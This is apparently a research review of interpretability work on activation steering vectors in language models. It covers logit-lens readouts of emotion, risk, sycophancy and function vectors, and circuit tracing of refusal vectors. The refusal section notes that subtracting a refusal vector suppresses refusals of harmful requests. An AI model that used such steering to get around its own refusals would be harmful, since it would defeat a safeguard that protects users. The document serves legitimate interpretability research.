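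For each layer from 20 to 29, they took the top ten tokens of the risky and safe vectors and judged by hand which were related to risk or safety. They found the lists interpretable at many layers, and the share of related tokens roughly tracked how well fine-tuning at that layer worked. Vectors trained directly by gradient descent were less readable, though their lists still contained many related tokens.

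The hand count can overstate how many tokens are interpretable. In the safe vector's list at layer 22, only "cautious" and "cautions" are plainly about caution. Six more tokens mean "less", "lower" or "reduction", and the other two are "clarinet" and a Hindi word for "if". The list is 80% interpretable if the words about reduction count as related to safety, and 20% if they don't.

The same study's vectors for identifying a hidden city or a hidden mathematical function were not readable. This could be because these tasks involve facts rather than attitudes, or because their best layers were earlier (15 for Tokyo and 2 for the function $3x+2$, compared with 22 for risk). A readout at layer 2 might be unreadable whatever the task.

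The projection also skips a normalization step. Gemma 3 normalizes the MLP's output again, with separate learned gains, before adding it to the residual stream. Both kinds of vector act before that step, so the vectors projected directly through $W_U$ are not the ones that enter the stream. The paper doesn't describe a correction for this, and correcting for it could make the lists look better or worse.

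### Layer depth and backtracking

Hollowell measured the effect of depth more precisely by ranking each emotion's own word among Gemma's 256,000 tokens. The median rank over 171 emotions was about 20,200 at layer 21 and 23,700 at layer 22, but improved to 5,400 at layer 23 and 3,900 at layer 24. Common emotion words did not become readable earlier than rare ones.

These ranks show that a vector can favor the relevant words and still have an incoherent top ten. A random direction would put a given word at about rank 128,000 on average. At layer 21, which Hollowell classes as unreadable, the typical emotion word is already in the top 8% of the vocabulary. At layer 24, which counts as legible, it is in the top 2% but still thousands of places below the top ten.

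Ward and colleagues computed a backtracking vector at each of 32 layers. The most effective came from around layer 10, below the layers whose vectors project onto "wait" and "but". For Wang and colleagues' risky and safe vectors, the layers with readable projections were also the effective ones. The two results need not conflict, because Ward and colleagues' best layer is a third of the way up their network and Wang and colleagues' is nearly halfway up theirs.

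Their score for that projection is coarse because it averages over every token that contains "wait" or "but", which would include "button" and "attribute". This could hide a strong push toward "Wait". But the later vectors get positive scores, so the measure can detect at least some projection onto these words.

Ward and colleagues needed this check because they measured backtracking by the share of output words that were "wait" or "hmm". When they checked by hand, about 83% of the sentences this method picked out were real backtracking, but a vector that simply promoted "Wait" would still have scored well on this measure.

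Ward and colleagues also found that the base model's vector and the reasoning model's vector both make the reasoning model backtrack, but neither makes the base model backtrack. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. A readout depends only on the vector and $W_U$, so unless fine-tuning changed $W_U$ a great deal, each vector would have nearly the same readout in both models, even though it changes the behavior of only one. Ward and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning taught the reasoning model to use a direction that already existed.

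### Extraction method

"Wait" may be missing from the backtracking vector's projection partly because the researchers usually took the vector at the start of the sentence before the model backtracked. The next word there is rarely "Wait", so there is little reason to expect the activation to promote it. Vectors taken at the backtracking itself were less effective for steering, so taking the vector earlier improved steering but may also have made the vector harder to read.

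The sycophancy readouts have a more serious problem. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling* computed the difference between a sycophantic and an honest activation for each of 200 pairs of prompts, then subtracted the mean difference, which is the contrastive vector, before computing the principal components. The components therefore describe how the pairs differ from one another and may not resemble what the pairs have in common.

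A principal component also has no natural sign, because reversing it gives an equally valid one. The paper nevertheless labels the positive ends analytical and the negative ends compliant. The words "only" and "alone" appear at the positive end in Qwen and at the negative end in Llama. The paper presents "representative" tokens from ten components, grouped under headings such as "Reasoning" and "Hedging". These lists are weak evidence about whether a sycophancy vector has a readable projection.

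The steering tokens show how much a vector's starting point can matter. To make a token for answering in French, Radevski and colleagues gave one copy of a frozen model the prompt plus a written instruction, and a second copy the same prompt plus a trainable vector. They adjusted the vector until the second copy's predictions matched the first's. They made tokens this way for 15 behaviors, covering language, length, letter case and number of sentences.

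Each language token was nearest to the name of its language, with a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.52. Length tokens were nearest to numbers such as "50" and "70". But each vector started as the average embedding of the words in its instruction, so the French token, for example, was already close to "French" before training. The similarity may only show that training didn't move the vectors far. These comparisons also use the model's input embeddings rather than $W_U$, so they are not logit-lens readouts.

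A separate composition token, which signals the model to follow several instructions together, started at zero, and training penalized any similarity to the behavior tokens. Its nearest words have cosines of only 0.09 to 0.10 and no evident connection to combining things. The token still improved results. On three-part combinations not seen in training, Qwen3-8B met all three requirements 59.5% of the time with the token, 33.2% without it, and 47.1% with the word "and" in its place.

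In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the researchers also tried starting the composition token from the embedding of "and". It scored 70.8% on new pairs, about the same as the 69.1% for the token that started at zero. If the token that started from "and" stayed close to that word, two tokens with the same function would have quite different nearest words, but the paper lists nearest words only for the token that started at zero.

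### Vocabulary, model family and lens

Emotions are a favorable case because each has a name and many related words. The stories used to compute the vectors also contain many emotional words, even when the story writer is not allowed to use the emotion's name or its synonyms. One story about desperation, for example, has a man facing arrest after losing his job and his wife. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story method and compared it with static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. Averages of static vectors reproduced the evidence that emotion can be decoded, and the static vectors for the emotion words alone reproduced most of it. Directions computed from the stories outperformed the emotion words' vectors by only 0.04 to 0.13 in AUC, a classification measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

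An emotion vector may therefore be readable largely because of the words in its source texts. Those words aren't sufficient, though, since the same stories gave unreadable vectors in Gemma's first 22 layers. A behavior can also have its own vocabulary without giving a readable vector. Refusal has typical phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but two of its three vectors in the table are unreadable. The readable one promotes words about illegality rather than refusal. It came from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, and its top tokens describe the requests better than the replies.

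Differences between model families are hard to isolate. The contrastive method gave a readable refusal vector in Qwen 3 8B and an unreadable one in Llama 3.2 3B, but the vectors came from different relative depths (layer 20 of 36 in Qwen and layer 12 of 28 in Llama). Claude's emotion readouts are cleaner than Gemma's with the same method and relative depth, but Hollowell used a base Gemma model, while Claude had been trained as an assistant. The two models also differ in developer and training data.

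Whether a vector is readable can also depend on its sign. The tokens at the bottom of an emotion vector's list are usually more mixed than those at the top, and neither Hollowell nor Sofroniew and colleagues interpret them one by one. Gemma's guilt vector most strongly suppresses "surprisingly", "seriously", "dramatically" and "dramatic". These words are related, but they aren't an obvious opposite of guilt. Many behaviors have no named opposite, so the negative direction may be unreadable even if the positive one is clear.

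The result also depends on whether one applies the model's final normalization before projecting. Hollowell's token lists come from multiplying the raw vector by $W_U$. Applying Gemma's normalization first made them noticeably worse. "Guilt" dropped out of the top five tokens for the guilt vector, and word fragments dominated the list for sadness. The normalization scales each dimension by a learned gain, and some gains are as large as 82. Hollowell argues that the raw projection is more appropriate for a difference of means, because such a vector lacks the baseline activity that limits the gains' effect in a real activation.

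That argument holds for finding which token directions a vector resembles. But when a researcher adds the vector to an activation, the model applies its gains to the vector along with the rest of the sum. The normalized list therefore better predicts the vector's effect through the direct path, though in this case it is harder to read. Gemma's emotion vectors evidently resemble emotion words more than they directly promote them.

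### Judging coherence

Most of these judgments come from someone who read the list of tokens already knowing what it should contain. Wang and colleagues knew which vector was meant to be safe when they counted safety words. A rater who expects caution will accept "reduction" as a match, but a rater who expects weight loss could accept it just as easily.

Showing only selected tokens makes this worse. *What Drives Representation Steering?* also projects the contributions of individual attention heads during steering onto tokens. One figure shows "never", "ephemeral" and "malignant" for a head in Gemma. The full list of 20 tokens, in an appendix, begins with "ciudad", "dis" and "ÔNG" and also contains "jButton". Readers can check the selection because the paper prints the full list, which few papers do.

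It is hard to judge any list of top tokens without comparing it to lists from random directions. Gemma 3 12B's residual stream has 3,840 dimensions, and its vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens. By the same rough estimate as for Llama, a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.074 with its closest token. The top scores in Wang and colleagues' two published lists are close to that, at 0.08 and 0.072. If these scores are cosines, as the paper's wording suggests, neither vector is much closer to its top token than a random direction would be.

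The shared meaning of the safe vector's tokens is better evidence than their scores, but it also has to be compared with a baseline. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, including across languages, so a random direction that matches one word for "reduce" will probably match several. It could produce a coherent-looking group by chance, though the group would seldom fit the behavior in question. Wang and colleagues did not count tokens for random directions. Hollowell used 200 random directions to check which words in ordinary text activate the emotion vectors most, but not to check the token lists.

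Some tokens may also rank high partly because their rows in $W_U$ are long, since a logit grows with the row's length as well as with its alignment to the vector. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that tokens with a low probability of being generated tend to have longer rows, which could explain some of the programming terms in the sycophancy lists. Ranking tokens by cosine similarity removes the effect of length, although the model itself ranks them by logit.

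*SV-Detect* treats tokens that appear at only one layer as likely artifacts and relies only on patterns that recur across several. This filters out some noise, but vectors from neighboring layers are often similar, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. A countable criterion is better, such as the one Nadaf uses for function vectors, which is how many of the top 50 tokens are correct outputs of the task. A behavior has no correct outputs, so to use a similar count, researchers would have to fix a list of relevant words before seeing the top tokens.

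A fair test would use vectors with a demonstrated effect on behavior, measured by something other than counting words. The researchers would choose the layers, lens and list length in advance and print the top and bottom tokens for every vector. As controls, they would include random directions and contrastive vectors computed after shuffling the examples' labels. The shuffled vectors preserve the general statistics of the model's activations but not the behavior.

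Raters who don't know where a token list came from could match it to one of four behaviors. With 20 lists, guessing would give five correct matches on average, and ten or more only about 1.4% of the time. The test should include some behaviors with characteristic words and some without, and use vectors from the same relative depths in several models. Otherwise a difference in readability could come from the vocabulary, the layer or the model.

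## Controlled tests of steering against decoding

A behavior like flattery has no right answer, so it is hard to say what a decoder should find when a vector produces it. If a vector instead makes a model do a simple word task, such as naming capital cities, researchers can count the correct answers and check whether a decoder finds the same capitals in the model's activations. Most of these experiments use function vectors, which make a model perform a task demonstrated by worked examples in a prompt.

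### The first readouts of function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built these vectors from the outputs of attention heads. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lists of paired examples, such as words with their antonyms, and recorded each head's average output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the list no longer demonstrated a task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact lists. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads that did most to restore the right answers. (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) credits Hendel and colleagues with discovering function vectors at the same time.)

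Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J questions without examples from six tasks. Adding the vectors at layer 9 of 28 raised its average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally completes "The word injure can be understood as a synonym for" with "harm", but with the antonym vector it writes "heal". The vectors have much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger later computation rather than act on the output directly.

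Five of the six vectors promote words that fit their tasks. For example, the capitals vector promotes "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", the plural vector promotes "cards" and "stocks", and the antonym vector promotes "counterpart", "wrong" and "negate". The English–French vector promotes a nonsensical list of tokens, although GPT-J translates 44.7% of words correctly with it.

The researchers then tested whether the top tokens are enough to make a vector work. For each task, they searched for a new vector whose readout matched the original's top 100 tokens. The new antonym vector had an accuracy of 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. Matching the scores of all 50,000 tokens raised it to 39.6%, so most of this vector's effect evidently lies outside its top 100. The capitals vector kept more of its effect with 100 tokens (58.1% accuracy, down from 83.2%), but matching all the tokens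 oddly reduced its accuracy to 29.0%. A complete set of scores determines nearly everything about a vector except its length, so the search procedure probably caused some of the losses.

### Twelve tasks in six models

Nadaf compared steering and decoding on a larger scale, using 12 tasks and six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The tasks range from plurals and capitals to spelling words backwards, and each has eight templates, such as "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =". Each function vector is contrastive. It is the mean activation on 15 questions, each preceded by five worked examples, minus the mean activation on the same questions without examples. For each template, Nadaf kept the accuracy at the best layer and strength, and counted an answer as right if it appeared in the first few generated tokens (five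 for most tasks).

To test decoding, Nadaf applied the logit lens to activations on bare questions, without steering. A task counts as decodable if, at the best layer, the top ten tokens include the start of the right answer more than 10% of the time. It counts as steerable if accuracy with the vector exceeds 10%. In the published counts (first column below), the mismatches are tasks where the vector elicits the answer but the lens doesn't find it, the reverse of what Nadaf expected.

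| Outcome, out of 72 pairs of task and model | Scored by best template | Scored by mean over templates |
|---|---|---|
| Steerable and decodable | 58 | 53 |
| Steerable, not decodable | 10 | 9 |
| Decodable, not steerable | 3 | 8 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 |

The asymmetry depends heavily on how one scores steering. The paper defines a steerable task by its mean accuracy over the eight templates, but the published counts match those based on the best template's accuracy. Using the mean accuracies, which the paper also lists, changes the counts to 9 and 8.

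Three of those 8 cases are sentiment flipping, the task of rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment. It has no single right token, so Nadaf checks whether the activation leans toward positive or negative words. Random guesses would be right about half the time, well above a 10% threshold. Without this task, the counts are 9 and 5. Nadaf also writes that steering accuracy never falls below decoding accuracy for any task in any model, but the paper's full table contains 12 exceptions. Some tasks are steerable without being decodable under either way of scoring, but the claim that tasks are hardly ever decodable without being steerable is much less secure.

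The main example is naming capitals with the Llama base model. Steering at layer 4 reaches an accuracy of 0.880 with the best template and averages 0.665 over all eight. The logit lens's best score is 0.056, at layer 32. That is the last layer, where the lens reads the model's own output, so it can't reveal an answer the model isn't about to give. The unsteered model names the right capital only 8% of the time, compared with 84% when the prompt includes five examples. The lens could still have found the capitals in a middle layer, and it didn't, but the 82-point gap mostly reflects the difference between a steered model that answers the question and an unsteered model that usually doesn't.

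The same is true of most of the other cases. In seven of the ten, the unsteered model answers correctly less than 10% of the time. The remaining three all involve naming a word's first letter, and their scoring may be at fault. Nadaf looks for the letter's token without a space before it, but after a prompt that ends in "is", a model would normally write a space and then the letter, which can be a different token. The instruction-tuned Gemma names the right letter for 41% of unsteered prompts, yet the lens's best score at any layer, including the last, is 0.081.

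### Stronger decoders

The tuned lens corrects for the change of coordinates between layers with a transformation, trained separately for each layer, that makes the layer's activations resemble the final ones. Nadaf used a restricted version that only rescales and shifts each coordinate:

$$T_\ell(h) = (1 + \delta_\ell) \odot h + b_\ell$$

With this lens, 13 of 14 gaps persisted. The exception was first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, where the score rose from 0.047 to 0.128, just over the threshold.

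Failure of this restricted lens is weaker evidence than failure of one that can also rotate the coordinates, because a restricted lens will miss more. Nadaf argues the opposite. A tuned lens is also trained to match the unsteered model's final activation, so even a perfect one may find nothing if that model is not about to name the capital. For capitals in Llama base, the tuned lens scored 0.056, the same as the logit lens, as expected if the best layer is the last, which needs no correction.

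The tuned-lens analysis starts from 14 gaps, rather than the 10 in the two-by-two table, apparently because of sentiment flipping. The two-by-two table scores this task by polarity, while the tuned-lens analysis seems to check for the answer's first token. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two tables match in every cell if sentiment flipping is reclassified as undecodable in five of the six models. It is steerable in four of those five, which gives the four extra gaps.

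Nadaf then trained a more flexible decoder, a small neural network called an MLP probe, to predict the answers from unsteered activations, and tested it on inputs it had not seen. Such a probe can score well without finding the answer, for example by always guessing the most common answers. As a control, Nadaf trained a second probe on the same activations after giving each input a random answer from the task's list. A gap counts as closed only if the real probe's ten guesses include the right answer at least 10% of the time and it beats the control by at least 5 percentage points. Five of the ten gaps close.

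| Task | Model | Steering (best template) | Logit lens | MLP probe | Control probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama base | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 | Closes |
| Categories ("a dog is an animal") | Llama base | 0.40 | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 | Closes |
| First letter | Llama instruct | 0.96 | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 | Closes |
| First letter | Gemma instruct | 1.00 | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 | Closes |
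| Capitals | Mistral instruct | 0.54 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 | Closes |
| First letter | Llama base | 0.46 | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 | Persists |
| Object colors | Llama base | 0.48 | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 | Persists |
| Object colors | Gemma instruct | 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 | Persists |
| Object colors | Mistral instruct | 0.88 | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 | Persists |
| Synonyms | Mistral instruct | 0.44 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 | Persists |

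Nadaf concludes that the models encode the first five sets of answers nonlinearly. But the only linear decoders in the comparison were the logit lens and the restricted tuned lens, and an ordinary linear probe might have found the answers too. A probe also learns from its training data which token stands for each answer, so it could recover first letters even if the lens test used the wrong version of the token.

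The five persistent gaps are weak evidence that the answers are undecodable. Three of them are for object colors, a task with only about eight possible answers. A probe allowed ten answers can include all of them regardless of the object, so the real probe can hardly beat the control. The probe also fails on tasks whose answers are certainly present. It scores 0 for plurals in both Gemma models, although the logit lens finds 80 to 90% of them. Nearly every noun has its own plural, and the probe is unlikely to produce a word that never appeared as an answer in its training data.

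### Readouts of the vectors themselves

The lenses and probes above are applied to unsteered activations, which don't contain the function vector. Nadaf's incoherent lists, such as the one with "deo" and "aber", come from decoding the vectors themselves, with the final normalization applied. Some are from vectors for past tenses, plurals and English–Spanish translation, which can steer with more than 0.90 accuracy. On average, only 0.3 to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens are correct answers to the task, depending on the model. The tuned lens raises the overall average only from 1.8% to 2.3%. The antonym vector's top tokens include "nts", "ible" and "ward".

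The first-letter vector is a partial exception. In Llama base, about 82% of its top tokens are single characters, which is the right kind of token, though they aren't the right letters for any particular word.

Nadaf presents these results as a replication of Todd and colleagues, whose readouts were mostly coherent, but the two studies use different models and different vectors. Todd and colleagues add up the outputs of a few heads chosen for their effect on the task. Nadaf subtracts whole activations, so the vector also includes everything else that distinguishes a prompt with examples from one without. Counting correct answers also understates coherence. A list full of plurals scores zero if none of them is among the 90 in the test set, and an antonym vector would score zero for "negate" and "counterpart". The tokens Nadaf prints are plainly incoherent, though, so the measure doesn't explain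 the whole difference.

### What the lens finds after steering

When a vector makes the instruction-tuned Mistral give the right answer, the logit lens can often detect that answer in the layers after the vector. With the object-color vector, the share of questions with the right color among the lens's top ten tokens rises from 1.2% to 91.8%. But in Llama base, the right capital is in the top ten for at most 7.8% of questions at any later layer. Nadaf infers that Mistral's vectors write answers into the residual stream in a readable form, whereas those in Llama and Gemma redirect attention or MLP processing in ways the lens can't detect.

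The Llama result can't mean quite that, because the lens output at the last layer is the model's own output. If the model names the capital next, the capital has to appear there. The lens could miss the capital if the model writes something else first, which the steering score allows. It could also miss it if the lens test used less effective settings or checked for the wrong version of the token. The three model families' tokenizers treat the space before a word differently, so a token mismatch could affect one family more than another.

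The contrast between model families is also narrower than it sounds, because Nadaf reports near-zero changes in Llama and Gemma only for tasks that were already undecodable. Across all 12 tasks in Llama base, steering accuracy correlates at 0.84 with the increase in how readable the answers are, so vectors that steer well there usually make the answers more readable too. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, capitals stay nearly unreadable after steering.

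Two further measurements that Nadaf cites in support don't clearly distinguish Mistral from the other models. The first is the recovery when activations from a run steered by the right template's vector replace those in a run steered by another template's vector. It averages 18 to 22% in Mistral, compared with 28 to 30% in Llama and 10 to 21% in Gemma. The second is the correlation between a vector's length and how well it transfers to other templates, which is 0.13 in the instruction-tuned Mistral and about zero in the base version.

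### Are function vectors instructions?

The two-by-two table can't support Nadaf's conclusion that function vectors encode computational instructions rather than answer directions. Suppose someone steered with the row of $W_U$ for "Paris" on a question the model would otherwise leave unanswered. That vector is an answer direction, but the case would still count as steerable and not decodable, because Nadaf applies the lens only to the unsteered activations.

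The readouts don't settle the question either. One vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, so it can't work by promoting a single answer. It could promote a class of answers, such as city names, or words that describe the task, such as "capital". Todd and colleagues found classes of answers in most of their readouts, but their rebuilt vectors suggest that promoting these words was usually not enough to reproduce the original vectors' effects.

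The layers where the vectors work are better evidence. Nadaf's vectors are most effective a median of 12 layers before the answers first become readable with the lens. They also transfer well between templates. In Llama base, antonym vectors have a mean accuracy of 0.738 on their own template and 0.744 on the other seven. Once the task is known, the similarity between two templates' vectors adds almost no information about transfer. These results are consistent with a vector that works through the indirect path.

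Higher accuracy on templates such as "The capital of France is" doesn't show that the vector specifies the task, because the templates already do. A vector that did little more than prompt an immediate short answer might raise accuracy on this template and every other template for capitals. In a stricter test, the antonym vector from Todd and colleagues raised the share of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7% in a sentence written to elicit a synonym.

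### Comparison with natural activations

If a function vector is an instruction the model itself uses, adding it might recreate the state that worked examples normally produce. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this for past tenses in Qwen2.5-7B and English–Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B. They started from prompts with shuffled examples and took natural activations from matching prompts with correct examples. Replacing the last token's activation with the natural one after every remaining layer made both models prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts. The table gives the effects of other interventions as percentages of that improvement.

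| Intervention at a single layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector, shortened to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural activation | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Another task's function vector, same length as the full one | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector, same length as the full one | 18% | −32% |

The full-strength vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering doesn't reproduce the natural activation at layers 7 and 8, where Shih and colleagues added the vectors, but these may be the wrong layers to compare. The vectors came from attention heads in layer 13 or later. The natural activation at layers 7 and 8 can't contain those heads' output, so it is not surprising that transplanting it does little. A comparison at the heads' own layers would be fairer.

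The comparison vectors give more direct evidence about whether the steering vectors are instructions. In Llama, only the vector for the right task worked. In Qwen, another task's vector worked about as well, so much of the effect there can't come from an instruction to form the past tense.

Shih and colleagues also added vectors at their usual layer and subtracted them at a later one. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. The models therefore don't seem to convert the vector quickly into a lasting task state. In another experiment, the prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment for 93% of pairs and Llama for 70%, but the effect of steering did not switch when the assignment did, which rules out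 a general signal for "the correct answer".

A supplementary test added the vector after the last layer, where only the direct path remains. The effect was −3% in Qwen and 6% in Llama, neither distinguishable from zero. Shih and colleagues don't rely on this test because one of its control vectors missed a numerical tolerance, but that problem doesn't affect the last-layer condition. If the result holds, the direct projection of these vectors through $W_U$ contributes almost nothing to their effect.

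The same researchers also created a contrasting case, in which an edit does change the information a model computes with. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write down each intermediate state. Then they flipped one bit of the state in the activations without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases under one set of rules for the moves and 91% under another. A function vector for the first set of rules produced the intended next state 64% of the time. At most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the researchers had edited, so similar behavior is poor evidence of a similar internal change.

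In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. This is little help in judging how unnatural a steered activation is, because there are only countably many prompts, and even a tiny random nudge would almost surely miss all of their activations. Distance from natural activations is more informative, and it can affect the output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering in a straight line with steering along a curve fitted to natural activations, in tasks such as finding the day four days after Monday. Steering along the curve gave outputs closer to the model's ordinary ones.

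### From tasks to behaviors

Because behaviors have no right answers, the two-by-two table has no direct equivalent for behavioral vectors, and its percentages say nothing about them.

The readouts of Nadaf's vectors are more relevant, because they show that a vector can work even when its readout is an incoherent list. If anything, function vectors should be easier to read than behavioral ones, because many tasks have a definite class of outputs, such as plurals or cities, that a vector could promote.

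Researchers could use the same controls for behavioral vectors, for example by comparing a sycophancy vector with equally long vectors for other behaviors, as Shih and colleagues did for tasks. If a formality vector made the model just as sycophantic, the name "sycophancy vector" would be misleading, whatever the vector's top tokens were. Todd and colleagues' test, which rebuilds a vector from its top 100 tokens, would be most useful for behavioral vectors with coherent readouts, such as the caution vector of Wang and colleagues. If the rebuilt caution vector no longer made the model choose safe options, the words about caution would describe the original vector but not explain how it works.

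## Tracing a refusal vector through attention and MLP layers

Function vectors have most of their effect through later layers. If refusal vectors work the same way, it makes sense to project both the vector and what later layers produce from it onto the vocabulary. Stephen Cheng, Sarah Wiegreffe and Dinesh Manocha do this in *What Drives Representation Steering?* Two of their refusal vectors project onto incoherent tokens, but what some attention heads produce from the same vectors projects onto words such as "forbidden" and "prohibited".

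### Three ways to obtain a refusal vector

The models are the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. For each model, Cheng and colleagues computed a contrastive vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. For Gemma and Llama, they also trained two vectors by gradient descent at the same layer as the contrastive one. The next-token vector makes example refusals more probable. The preference vector is trained on pairs of answers to the same request and makes the refusal more probable relative to the helpful answer.

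Each of these vectors makes its model refuse at least 97% of harmless requests when added at every position, and suppresses refusals of harmful requests when subtracted. The methods aren't fully independent, because some of the training answers came from models steered with the contrastive vector.

### Patching whole answers

Activation patching measures how much one part of a model contributes to an output. Researchers run the model twice, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and see how far the output moves. Usually the two runs have different prompts and the output is a single token. Cheng and colleagues gave both runs the same prompt, steered only one of them, and covered the entire answer:

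1. The steered model writes an answer.
2. The steered and unsteered models both read this answer, and the researchers record which next token each one prefers at every position.
3. Where the two tokens differ, the score $m$ is the logit of the steered model's token minus the logit of the unsteered model's token.
4. For each connection between two components, the researchers estimate how much $m$ rises if only that connection carries its steered value.
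5. They average the estimates over positions and answers.

They repeated this with answers from the unsteered model and used only requests where steering had switched the model between refusing and complying. The resulting circuits therefore describe successful steering and can't explain why it sometimes fails.

A connection, or edge, runs from the output $u$ of one component to the input $w$ of a later one. Qwen has almost 196,000 of them from the steering layer onward, too many to test one at a time, so Cheng and colleagues approximated each edge's effect with gradients:

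$$\mathrm{effect}(u,w) \approx (u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{base}})^\top\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\partial m}{\partial w}\bigg|_{\text{strength } \frac{i}{T}\alpha}$$

The first factor is how much steering changes the output of $u$. The second is how sensitive the score is to the input of $w$, averaged over $T = 10$ steering strengths from weak to full. The averaging matters for components with a threshold. In the four-coordinate model, the derivative of "sorry" with respect to the mode is 0 up to a strength of 0.5 and 4 beyond it. A gradient at strength zero would miss the effect, but the average over the ten strengths is 2, which equals the increase in "sorry".

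To build a circuit, the researchers kept the highest-scoring edges on paths from the steering layer to the output and reset all other edges to their unsteered values. They called a circuit faithful if it recovered 85% of the steering effect on $m$. The table shows the size of each contrastive vector's circuit and where the most important tenth or so of its edges lead.

| Model | Edges needed, out of all edges | Top edges into MLPs | Into attention values | Into queries and keys | Into the unembedding |
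|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 900 of 8,790 (10%) | 50% | 16% | 0% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13,500 of 124,441 (11%) | 53% | 32% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16,100 of 195,865 (8%) | 56% | 24% | 6% | 14% |

The edges outside the circuit recover almost nothing. But 13,500 edges is still a lot to understand, and the circuits appear to have been tested on the same answers used to find them.

### Different vectors, similar circuits

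The three kinds of vector point in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits are much more alike. Cheng and colleagues compared smaller circuits for one vector with larger circuits for another and found that the larger circuit contained about 90% or more of the smaller one's edges. A circuit found with the contrastive vector also recovers most of the next-token vector's effect, and the same holds for the other combinations. A random circuit twice the size recovers less than 10% of the effect.

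This agrees with the earlier experiments on perpendicular vectors that have the same effect, and is another reason to expect little from the vectors' own readouts.

Cheng and colleagues could also zero about 85% of the vectors' coordinates in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama and keep most of the steering effect, if they chose which ones to drop by the average gradient. The remaining coordinates overlap between the three kinds of vector more than chance would predict. Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary uses every coordinate, so an incoherent token list may partly reflect coordinates that steering doesn't need. Projecting the reduced vectors would be an easy way to check.

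### Where a head looks and what it copies

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head does two separable things. Its QK part (for query and key) determines where to look. It compares the current position's query with the key of every earlier position and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. Its OV part (for output and value) determines what to copy from those positions. If $x_j$ is the normalized residual stream at position $j$, written as a row, the head's output at position $i$ is

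$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $A_{ij}$ are the attention weights and $W_{OV}$ is the head's value matrix multiplied by its output matrix.

Now add $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at every position. The normalization before the head divides each position by its new size, $r_j = \mathrm{rms}(h_j + \alpha v)$, and multiplies by the learned gains $g$. Because both steps act on a sum, the result separates into two terms:

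$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{r_j}\,(g \odot h_j)\,W_{OV} \;+\; \Big(\alpha\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{r_j}\Big)\,(g \odot v)\,W_{OV}$$

The vector at the end, $(g \odot v)W_{OV}$, is what Cheng and colleagues call the steering value vector. To compute it, one scales $v$ by the normalization weights and multiplies by the head's OV matrix. The bracket in front of it is just a number, positive whenever $\alpha$ is. The prompt and the attention weights can therefore change how much of the steering value vector a head writes, but not its direction. Wherever the head looks, it finds the same $v$. (Gemma normalizes again after attention, which requires a second multiplication by gains.)

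Each head after the steering layer has its own steering value vector, which the logit lens maps to a fixed list of top tokens.

### Readable words from unreadable vectors

The table shows the first five tokens of each list, unfiltered. The raw vectors are the two that gave incoherent readouts in the earlier comparison of refusal vectors.

| Vector | Projected directly | Through one head | Sum over all heads |
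|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, next-token | "disambiguazione", "httphttps", "Lähteet", "bpy", "StoryboardSegue" | Layer 16, head 1: "prohibition", "########.", "DockStyle", "forbidding", "prohibiting" | "#", "FormTagHelper", "sickening", an end-of-text marker, "(" |
| Llama, contrastive | "istan", "nowhere", "sympath", "Raymond", "slang" | Layer 15, head 15: "forbidden", "prohibited", "neither", "forbid", "Neither" | "safer", "遍", "Pek", "JECT", "survival" |

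About half of the Gemma head's top twenty tokens are forms of "prohibit" or "forbid", and most of the rest concern safety or prevention. The Llama head's list also includes "cannot" and "taboo". Another Gemma head, in layer 23, promotes negations in several languages, including "wouldn", "keine", "geen" and "não". Neither raw vector produces a list this consistent.

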